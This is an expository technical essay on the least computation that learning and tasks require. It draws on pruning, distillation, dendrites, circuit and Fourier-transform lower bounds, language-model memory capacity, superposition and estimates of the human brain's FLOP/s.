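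For language models, learning from a teacher (distillation) seems to reduce the compute a small model needs without extending what it can eventually learn. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They conclude that distillation cannot beat direct training on text when both have enough data or compute. Below a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student, distillation gives a better student, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. If there is no teacher and only one small model is needed, direct training is the better choice. A better teacher can also produce a worse student. These results concern how well models predict English web text, so small models might still need a teacher to learn particular skills.

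### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the connections that survive pruning could have learned the task by themselves. In their main procedure, they repeatedly train a network and prune it, typically deleting 20% of the remaining weights each round. They then reset the surviving weights to their initial random values before the next round, whereas the usual method continues from the trained values.

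Frankle and Carbin call the surviving network a winning ticket if it can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, the network reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, it still performed as well as the full network. But when Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections and drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the full network's once only 21% of the weights were left.

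Frankle and Carbin conjecture, but did not test, that training mostly finds and trains a subnetwork that happened to start with suitable weights. A larger network would then learn more easily because it contains more candidate subnetworks, and most of its weights would not be needed once training had found a suitable one.

Finding a ticket this way takes 16 training runs. Between runs, 20% of the remaining weights are deleted, which leaves about 3.5% of the original weights after 15 rounds. If the hardware could skip deleted weights, this would take about five times as much arithmetic as training the full network once. On ordinary hardware it would take closer to 16 times as much.

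Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found many cases in which a small network did not need special starting weights. They looked mainly at methods that remove whole channels, which are groups of units, and trained the resulting small networks from new random weights. With a comparable amount of training compute, these networks usually did as well as the pruned and fine-tuned versions, or better. One image network scored 73.3% at full size, 72.6% after pruning and fine-tuning, and 73.0% when the pruned design was trained from scratch. For these designs, the large network was useful at most for finding a good architecture.

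Training from scratch fell short only when they deleted individual weights and tested on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Frankle and Carbin agree that a network can often learn from a random start after moderate pruning, but argue that the starting weights matter only after heavy pruning. On one network for which both groups had results, they found that the original starting weights gave no advantage with 80% of the weights pruned but a large one with up to 98.5% pruned. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) notes that some newer methods, which adjust the weights and choose the connections together, beat retraining from a random start.

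The original procedure also failed on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that a subnetwork of ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 73.7% on ImageNet when retrained from its starting weights. That was 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.4% that the same connections reached from new random weights. But when retrained from the weights it had about 5.5% of the way through training, the subnetwork matched the full network. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that resetting to weights from early in training, rather than to the starting weights, has also produced working subnetworks in transformers.

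Frankle and colleagues explain this with a stability test. They trained two copies of a network on the same examples in different random orders, then blended the copies' weights in varying proportions. When the copies split early in training, the blends had high error, so the order of the examples still determined which solution the network would reach. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they had passed this stage.

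A dense network may therefore matter most for the first few percent of training. However, the weights to keep were chosen at the end of a full training run, so the experiment does not show that an engineer could identify the useless weights at the 5.5% mark and delete them. If someone found a reliable way to do that, most of training would need only the small network, and the computation needed for learning would fall towards that needed for running.

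### Learning signals in dendrites

When an action turns out badly, a brain has to work out which of its synapses to change. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed. Nobody has found an exact equivalent in the brain. A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, and if those were only the cell's own spikes, every synapse that had been active would get the same signal. Dendrites could carry several separate signals, which would give a purpose to local spikes that never reach the cell body.

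Some evidence from living animals fits this idea. In a 2025 *Science* study, Takaki Komiyama's group followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen when neighbouring synapses were active at the same time, while those on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen when the cell itself fired. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*, Komiyama says this shows different compartments of one neuron doing separate computations.

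Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, trained mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the sound produced stronger responses in the tuft dendrites of cells in the auditory cortex, but not in the basal dendrites of the same type of cell.

Some dendritic events seem to act as teaching signals. According to the review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023), a single long calcium event in the distant dendrites of a hippocampal neuron can strengthen synapses active within seconds before or after it. These events occur, for example, when an animal explores a new place. In the cerebellum, a region important for movement, each Purkinje cell receives input from a climbing fibre. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that this input signals to the cell's dendrites how large an error was,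 not only that one occurred.

Dendrites can affect a cell's output as well as its learning, so they may matter even when the animal is not learning. In the fear experiment, the stronger tuft responses also made the cells fire more. The review *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* (2024) describes learning that changes how easily a dendrite produces spikes, which also affects the cell's output. An emulator with fixed synapses might safely simplify a dendrite that an emulator of a learning cell would have to model in detail, but how much detail each one needs is unknown.

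### Artificial networks with dendritic wiring

If dendrites help a system learn, copying their layout might help artificial networks. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) describes networks whose first hidden layer represents dendrites and whose second represents cell bodies. Each dendrite receives input from only 16 pixels and connects to only one cell body. With 784-pixel images, 512 dendrites, 256 cell bodies and ten possible answers, such a network has about 11,000 weights, compared with about 535,000 for a fully connected network with the same layer sizes.

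On five sets of small images, the dendritic networks matched the best fully connected ones with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. The fully connected networks began to overfit as they grew, but the dendritic ones did not at the sizes tested. The dendritic networks' advantage was larger when each training batch contained only one class of image, which usually makes a network forget earlier classes. The best dendritic network scored 59.7% on this test, compared with 28.5% for the fully connected one.

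The comparison overstates the dendritic design's advantage, because fully connected networks are a weak standard for images. On CIFAR-10, the dendritic networks reached at most 60% accuracy, while Urban and colleagues reached 91% with a distilled convolutional student with 1 million parameters. Much of the advantage also came from sparse wiring in general. The gap narrowed when Chavlis and Poirazi compared their design with randomly wired sparse networks that sampled the image in the same way, although the dendritic version remained somewhat more efficient. They also point out that their software does extra arithmetic during training to keep the missing connections at zero.

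These networks are small both during and after learning, so they do not support the idea that learning needs spare structure. They suggest that a well-chosen layout can reduce how much spare structure learning needs.

### Stating which cost an estimate covers

A brain keeps learning throughout life, so an adult brain still uses the structure that serves learning. When a deployed network's weights are fixed, its operator can remove anything that only training used, though this may make further training harder. For instance, if a network's 4-bit weights can only take values 0.05 apart, a training step that should change a weight by 0.001 leaves it unchanged unless the computer also keeps a more precise copy of the weight.

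Anyone estimating computation should therefore state whether the figure covers running a system, training it, or both. For an artificial network, working backwards through the layers takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running them forwards, so training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of reading it. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter requires 200 billion tokens, which takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 600 billion. Busbridge and colleagues note that widely used models typically take much more computation to run than to train. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient for training alone, because running the smaller model saves more computation than the extra training uses.

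The compute a neuron needs for learning depends heavily on how often its synapses update. The smallest emulator of the rat cell uses about 10⁷ FLOP/s and does not learn. If a cell has 10,000 synapses and each update takes 10 FLOPs, updating every synapse once per millisecond would take 10⁸ FLOP/s, ten times what the emulator uses. Updating each synapse once per second would take 10⁵ FLOP/s, or 1% of what the emulator uses. The hippocampal rule works even when seconds separate a synapse's activity from the teaching signal, which suggests that infrequent updates may sometimes be enough. A rule that depends on the exact timing of neighbouring inputs could need much more frequent updates.

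## Looking for the least computation a task requires

The emulators, pruned networks and tiny adders in the previous sections all set upper limits. Lower limits are much rarer, because each one needs a proof that no smaller design would work.

The easiest lower limits come from counting the inputs any method must process. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a 1982 computer chip. Byrnes finds it plausible to object that real-time vision takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is more operations per second than the chip has clock cycles. A million pixels at 30 frames a second is 30 million pixels a second, while a 286 ran at roughly 10 million cycles a second. But the argument depends on the chosen input.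 At 10,000 pixels and 10 frames a second, the system has only 100,000 pixels a second to process, and the objection fails.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

For a very small function, a computer can find the least computation by search. A Boolean circuit computes a function using gates, such as AND and OR, that each combine two yes-or-no values. Donald Knuth worked through all of the roughly 4 billion functions of five yes-or-no inputs and found that none needs more than 12 gates. With six inputs, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions.

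*On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) defines the general task, the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, as deciding whether some circuit of at most a given number of gates produces a given complete table of a function's outputs. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because one only has to count its gates and run it on every row of the table. Finding one seems to be hard, but nobody appears to have proved this. A proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

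That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* for Computational Complexity. Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime. He points out that proving no efficient method solves a hard problem would require showing that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails, along with infinitely many other algorithms.

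Researchers made progress on related problems in 2026. idw's *New Research Establishes Fundamental Complexity Limit for Quantum Circuit Optimization* (2026) describes a proof about Clifford circuits, a restricted kind of quantum circuit. Finding a small enough equivalent for any such circuit is at least as hard as finding a route that visits every point of a grid-like network exactly once, which computer scientists believe to be intractable. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of their titles concerns the smallest-circuit problem for ordinary circuits.

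Some of the evidence that small circuits are hard to find weakened in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that any method for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, must take time that grows as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. Many claims of hardness assumed it, including those in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), from July. Small circuits may still be as hard to find as ever, because the new algorithm is far from fast.

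Even a fast method for the smallest-circuit problem would not help with a neuron, because the problem requires knowing the output for every possible input. The model rat cell had 1,278 synapses, which gives about 10³⁸⁵ combinations of active and silent synapses in one millisecond. Researchers have outputs for only a sample of these combinations, and a small circuit that fits the sample may be wrong for the others.

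### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform turns N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all N inputs, so calculating them one by one takes about N² steps. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method. It splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results with N weighted sums. It transforms the halves the same way, by splitting them into quarters, and so on. With 2²⁰ samples (about a million), there are 20 rounds of N sums.

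| Method | Order of growth | Steps for 2²⁰ samples, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | N² | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Cooley and Tukey's algorithm, 1965 | N log N | 21 million |
| Order proved optimal in November 2026 | N√(log N) | 4.7 million |

In 1964, an estimate of the computation this task requires, based on the best published method, would have been too high by a factor of more than 50,000. An estimate based on the 1965 algorithm would still have been too high by a factor of about 4.5 at this size.

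The second mistake was easier to make because a partial proof seemed to support it. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern considered methods in which each step adds two earlier values, with weights no larger than 1. Every value can be written as a row of N numbers that record how it depends on the inputs. Any N rows form a square table, from which a number called the determinant can be calculated. At the start, the only rows are those of the inputs, and the largest determinant is 1. Each step adds a row that combines two earlier ones, which can at most double the largest determinant. The finished transform's rows have a determinant of N^(N/2), so any such method needs at least (N/2) log₂ N steps. For 2²⁰ samples, that is 10.5 million steps. The 1965 algorithm, which meets the restriction on weights, takes 21 million.

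Ailon (2014), in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation*, noted that this proof gives no lower bound for the normalised transform, which divides every output by √N and so has a determinant of absolute value 1. Without restricting the weights, nobody had proved in over 40 years that the number of operations must grow faster than N.

OpenAI's proof of 24 November 2026 set a lower limit on the computation needed for the Fourier transform and gave a faster method than the fast Fourier transform (FFT). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the computational model, a linear circuit in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two available values. The weights can be any numbers, and the amount of computation is the number of gates. A transform of N values needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates, and N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough,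 for any ε above zero. OpenAI checked both limits in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

Morgenstern's result still holds, so any circuit that does so much better must use weights that exceed 1 and grow with N. Large weights magnify rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of FLOPs needed for a stated accuracy, and it ignores the time spent moving data. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the 1965 algorithm. The least computation a task requires is well defined only for a given accuracy and set of permitted operations, just as the computation needed to emulate a neuron depends on the error measure.

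### Other lower limits proved in 2026

A network layer that processes many inputs at once multiplies two matrices, so the number of operations matrix multiplication requires matters for most artificial networks. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. By August 2026 the lowest known exponent was 2.37117, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), by William Gasarch in Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI then proved that any circuit of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions.

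For n = 1,000, the limit is 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method and a million numbers in the answer. The limit applies only to methods that work for all matrices. A trained layer has one particular matrix of weights, which may have regularities that reduce the computation needed. Gasarch notes that no matching limit exists for Boolean circuits.

Other proofs leave a similar gap between the minimum computation they establish and what the best known method uses. The permanent is a sum over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix, and it is much harder to calculate than the determinant. Anthropic proved in November that calculating the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. If c were 1, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would need at least about 3 million operations. Aaronson (2026),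 in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is about 10³⁰¹ for this matrix.

For unrestricted Boolean circuits, researchers had long struggled to prove lower bounds above a small multiple of the number of inputs. In 2002, Kazuo Iwama and Hiroki Morizumi proved a lower bound of about 5n gates, but only for circuits without XOR gates. OpenAI's matrix paper contains a stronger bound for checking whether a list has any repeated items. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, carried that bound over to ordinary Boolean circuits in Lean. For a list of N bits, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as N(log N)^η, where η is a positive number nobody has yet calculated.

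The result closest to neurons concerns circuits with two layers of threshold gates, which are essentially point neurons. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) constructs a function of n inputs that such a circuit needs at least about n³ / (log n)¹² connections to compute, or even to approximate much better than by guessing. If the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the bound for a million inputs is about 250 connections, too few to reach most of the inputs. A lower bound on how computation grows with input size may therefore rule out nothing at the size of any real brain or network. The function was also built for the proof, and there is no reason to think that a brain computes it.

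Experts can be wrong about the least computation a task requires when no one has proved a lower bound. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that most specialists believed no algorithm could multiply n-digit numbers in less than order n log n time, until OpenAI's October algorithm did.

### What a system must store

Lower limits on memory are easier to find than lower limits on arithmetic. If a system could have learned any one of K equally likely things, and reliably shows which one it learned, it must hold at least log₂ K bits. Someone who can recite 1,000 random digits has stored at least 3,322 bits.

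*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to measure the capacity of language models. The researchers trained GPT-style models on random strings of bits. Because these strings contain no patterns, a model can predict them only by storing them, and the improvement in its predictions measures how many bits it has stored. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

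In part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on facts about invented people and found a lower figure, about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not change this, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits. The two experiments count different things, and neither rules out a design that stores more. Both figures are well below the 16 bits normally used to store a weight, which fits the finding that many models tolerate light rounding.

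At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama model of that size on about 16 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. The model must have kept regularities and a small selection of facts, and discarded almost everything else.

These limits apply to memory, not arithmetic. A printed phone book holds millions of bits and calculates nothing. But too little memory can be enough to rule out a machine. Byrnes adds that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and his hunch is that this can't hold enough cached knowledge to do what humans do. The chip would also be too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it was needed.

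Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information, far less than its roughly 100 trillion synapses might suggest. That is at most about one bit for every 1,000 synapses. If so, what a person has learned would fit in about 12.5 gigabytes, whereas one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes.

Byrnes's limit of 100 billion bits looks generous on a rough calculation. A 30-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 630 million waking seconds, and would have had to store almost 160 new bits in each to reach that limit. Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated from memory tests that people retain only one or two bits a second, or about a billion over a lifetime. But these tests cover what people can recall or recognise, and leave out skills such as walking or telling faces apart. The eyes send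 the brain something like 10 million bits a second, so people take in enough information to store far more than Byrnes's limit. Byrnes's figure is an estimate of how much they keep, which nobody has measured for perception and movement.

### Measuring complexity without building a smaller model

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down, in this case the training data, with the help of a model:

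L(data) = L(model) + L(data, given the model).

A complicated model takes more bits to state but leaves fewer errors to correct. Writing out a large network's weights would take far more bits than the data, so Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, encoded the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits in batches. The sender and the receiver both have the images and the same training program. The sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed, both sides train a network on them, and the network's predictions then shorten the code for the next batch. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The labels would take 199,000 bits without a model. This method took 4,100 bits, although the networks had far more than 4,100 weights.

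The measure shows that the rule linking these images to their labels is simple, but it is another upper limit, because a shorter code might exist. It also does not count arithmetic, although the receiver has to train a network several times to decode a message of half a kilobyte.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which training has to be able to adjust a network. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, froze a network's random starting weights θ₀ and trained only a short list of numbers z:

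θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix that spreads each number in z over all the weights. They lengthened z until the network reached 90% of its normal performance. A fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed 750 numbers to recognise handwritten digits. Across 20 such networks of different sizes, the number of weights varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension only by about a third.

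The intrinsic dimension depends on both the task and the architecture. A small convolutional network needed only 290 numbers for the digits, but 1,400 when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The fully connected network, which ignores which pixels are neighbours, needed 750 with or without scrambling. Each network still uses all its weights whenever it runs, so a small intrinsic dimension doesn't by itself reduce the arithmetic.

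The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. Suppose that training has reached a low point in the loss. The coefficient λ describes how fast the volume V of nearby weights that do almost as well shrinks as one tolerates less extra loss ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. With two weights a and b and a loss of a² + b², the acceptable region is a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width grows as √ε, so λ is ½. In general, λ is half the number of weights when every weight matters separately, and less when some are redundant. Halving the tolerated loss takes λ more bits of precision in the weights.

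Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by letting the weights wander randomly near the trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples. They tested the estimate on deep linear networks, which have no non-linear step and for which theory gives the exact answer, and it was accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Ordinary networks have no known answer to compare with, and the estimate depends on settings such as how far the weights wander. Like the other two measures, it can show that a network is simpler than its parameter count, but it doesn't say how many FLOPs the simpler version would take.

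### Superposition

A network can also compute more than its structure suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have units when few features are active at once. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Assuming one feature per unit would therefore underestimate how many features such a network represents.

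The simplest networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" compress a list of features x into a small layer, then reconstruct an approximation of it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. With two units and five rare features, training can arrange the features as five directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours each receive 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). A bias of −0.31 removes this interference and reduces the active feature to 0.69.

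If two features that are not neighbours are active together, the network outputs zero for both and 0.31 for the feature between them. When each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, this happens for about one input in 2,000. The network represents five features with two units, but it makes these rare errors. An investigator who tested it only on common inputs might never see them.

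Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) worked out limits on superposition in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The number of units needed to represent m features can grow as slowly as log m, but computing m new features, such as whether both inputs in each of many pairs are active, takes at least on the order of √(m log m) units and m log m parameters. A layer of n units can therefore compute at most about n² / log n features, or about 100,000 for 1,000 units, ignoring constant factors.

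Part of this limit comes from how much information the parameters must store. A network that can be set up to rearrange 1,000 features into any order needs a different parameter setting for each of the 1,000! orders, so its parameters must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500. Pruning and distillation cannot go below that figure if the smaller network must still be able to produce every order.

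Superposition does not increase the computation needed to emulate a network, since one can simply run the network itself. It matters when replacing the network with a tidier design, because a version with a separate unit for each of 100,000 features could need more arithmetic than the original.

### Reuse over time

A small device can also do a lot of computing by running for a long time. To check whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of ones, a machine can read the bits one at a time and keep a single bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a one. A circuit that answers in one pass, using a layer of AND gates that feed one OR gate, needs 2¹⁹, or 524,288, AND gates, one for each string with an odd number of ones. The machine's structure looks simple because it reuses the same part 20 times.

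Even a tiny machine can run for an enormous number of steps. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with five states and two symbols can run for at most 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape if it eventually stops. A table of ten rules describes the machine that reaches this limit, but nobody could have read its running time off the table. The proof had to deal with every other machine of that size.

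Memory does not limit running time much either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a result that a one-tape machine can be simulated in memory that grows as the two-fifths power of its running time. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 63,000 cells. Such simulations save memory by repeatedly recalculating intermediate results, so they take far longer than the original machine.

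Recurrent circuits in the brain reuse structure in this way, and so do language models that write out their reasoning. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems that shallow threshold circuits can solve. If it first writes enough intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

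The total FLOP count for a task is the count for one pass multiplied by the number of passes. A recurrent network of 1,000 fully connected units has a million weights and uses about 2 million FLOPs per pass. At 100 passes a second, it performs 7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs in an hour. Studying a single pass may not reveal a shortcut for a task that needs the whole hour.

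## Estimating capability from brain size, parameters and training compute

Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the computation needed for anything a whole brain does, so people estimate an amount that would be enough. Carlsmith's review for Open Philanthropy compared four ways of doing this, which gave figures from 10¹² to 10²² FLOP/s. Much of that range comes from choices about what to count rather than disputed facts about the brain.

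### Four methods for one brain

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. He assumes that a spike reaches each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, but the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

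In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for complications, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when neurons fire falls within the same range if it takes between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within it too, and that other signals, such as diffusing chemicals, add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

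The functional method takes a part of the brain whose task a computer can already do and scales up the computation to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's task, which he took to be detecting edges and motion, needs 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1 million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which suggests 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.

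The two ranges do not overlap, although both start from the retina. Moravec estimated the computation needed for a task and left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. The networks emulate the retina's output, and their size partly reflects their designers' choices.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute from the visual cortex. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes about as well as people do uses roughly 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if it only classified photographs, scaling up by neuron count would give just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the networks fail on distorted pictures that people recognise easily. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence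 that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound on its computation. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature (Landauer's principle). The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Anders Sandberg, who used a lower energy per bit, got 1.6 × 10²². If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, the limit on bits erased per second is also an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

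That limit is probably very loose. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an axon spends energy along its whole length to carry a spike, which erases no bits. A single spike in the cortex uses enough energy to erase more than ten billion bits, and Byrnes doubts that it does nearly that much unavoidable computation.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move signals. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections a second. The few computers it examined had about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 1.7 billion crossings a second. At that ratio, the brain would have between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nobody has shown that brains balance communication and arithmetic the way computers do, and Carlsmith had not checked the estimate.

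Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. Carlsmith's median estimate for the kind of brain model the mechanistic method describes was also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements by a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, and Carlsmith warns that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

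The same kind of count greatly overestimates the capacity of Nvidia's V100, a chip Carlsmith uses for comparison. The V100 has 21 billion transistors and runs at about 1.5 billion cycles a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is about 300,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it performs. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith lists overestimates of this kind among the reasons fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s might be enough for a brain.

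### What dendrites add to the total

The emulators of the rat cell show how much the total depends on the model of a single neuron. The first layer of Beniaguev's network performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-adds per simulated millisecond, and the other six layers together perform 3.4 million. Carlsmith rounds the sum to 10 million. Each multiply-and-add takes two FLOPs, so emulating one cell takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and emulating 10¹¹ cells would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 2 million times Carlsmith's median.

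The 8,104-parameter Branch-ELM from Spieler and colleagues matched that accuracy. At two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond, it needs 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the brain. Updating the fading trace of each input adds about 16%. The estimate for the brain therefore fell more than a thousandfold within three years, without any new findings about the neuron being copied.

The table compares this with other models that Carlsmith considered. The last row is a very rough guess.

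| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, run every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows ion channels at one point | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Branch-ELM with 8,104 parameters | 16 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Convolutional network with seven layers | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
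| Detailed simulation of the rat cell | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

Even the Branch-ELM figure is 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but multiplying by 10¹¹ treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, only 16 billion of them in the cortex. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a few inputs each, and Ujfalussy's group predicted a granule cell's voltage well by simple addition. Applying the per-neuron Branch-ELM figure to cortical neurons alone gives 2.6 × 10¹⁷. Other corrections would raise the estimate, because many human cortical cells have several times as many synapses as the emulated cell, and the emulator does not learn.

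Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little. Suppose each branch adds up its own inputs and applies a non-linear rule to the total. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of these rules cannot exceed the number of inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, at a price of 1 FLOP per addition and 10 FLOPs per non-linear rule:

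- A point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one rule, which costs 1,010 FLOPs.
- A neuron with 10 branches of 100 inputs each spends 110 FLOPs per branch, then 20 at the cell body, which comes to 1,120 FLOPs.

Each branch adds 11 FLOPs, 10 for its rule and 1 to add its result at the cell body. Even with one branch per input, this adds only 11,000 FLOPs, about 11 times what the point neuron uses. Several experts found this argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. The argument would fail if each branch's rule took many FLOPs to compute, or if every branch could influence every other, as the hidden layer in Spieler's emulator allows.

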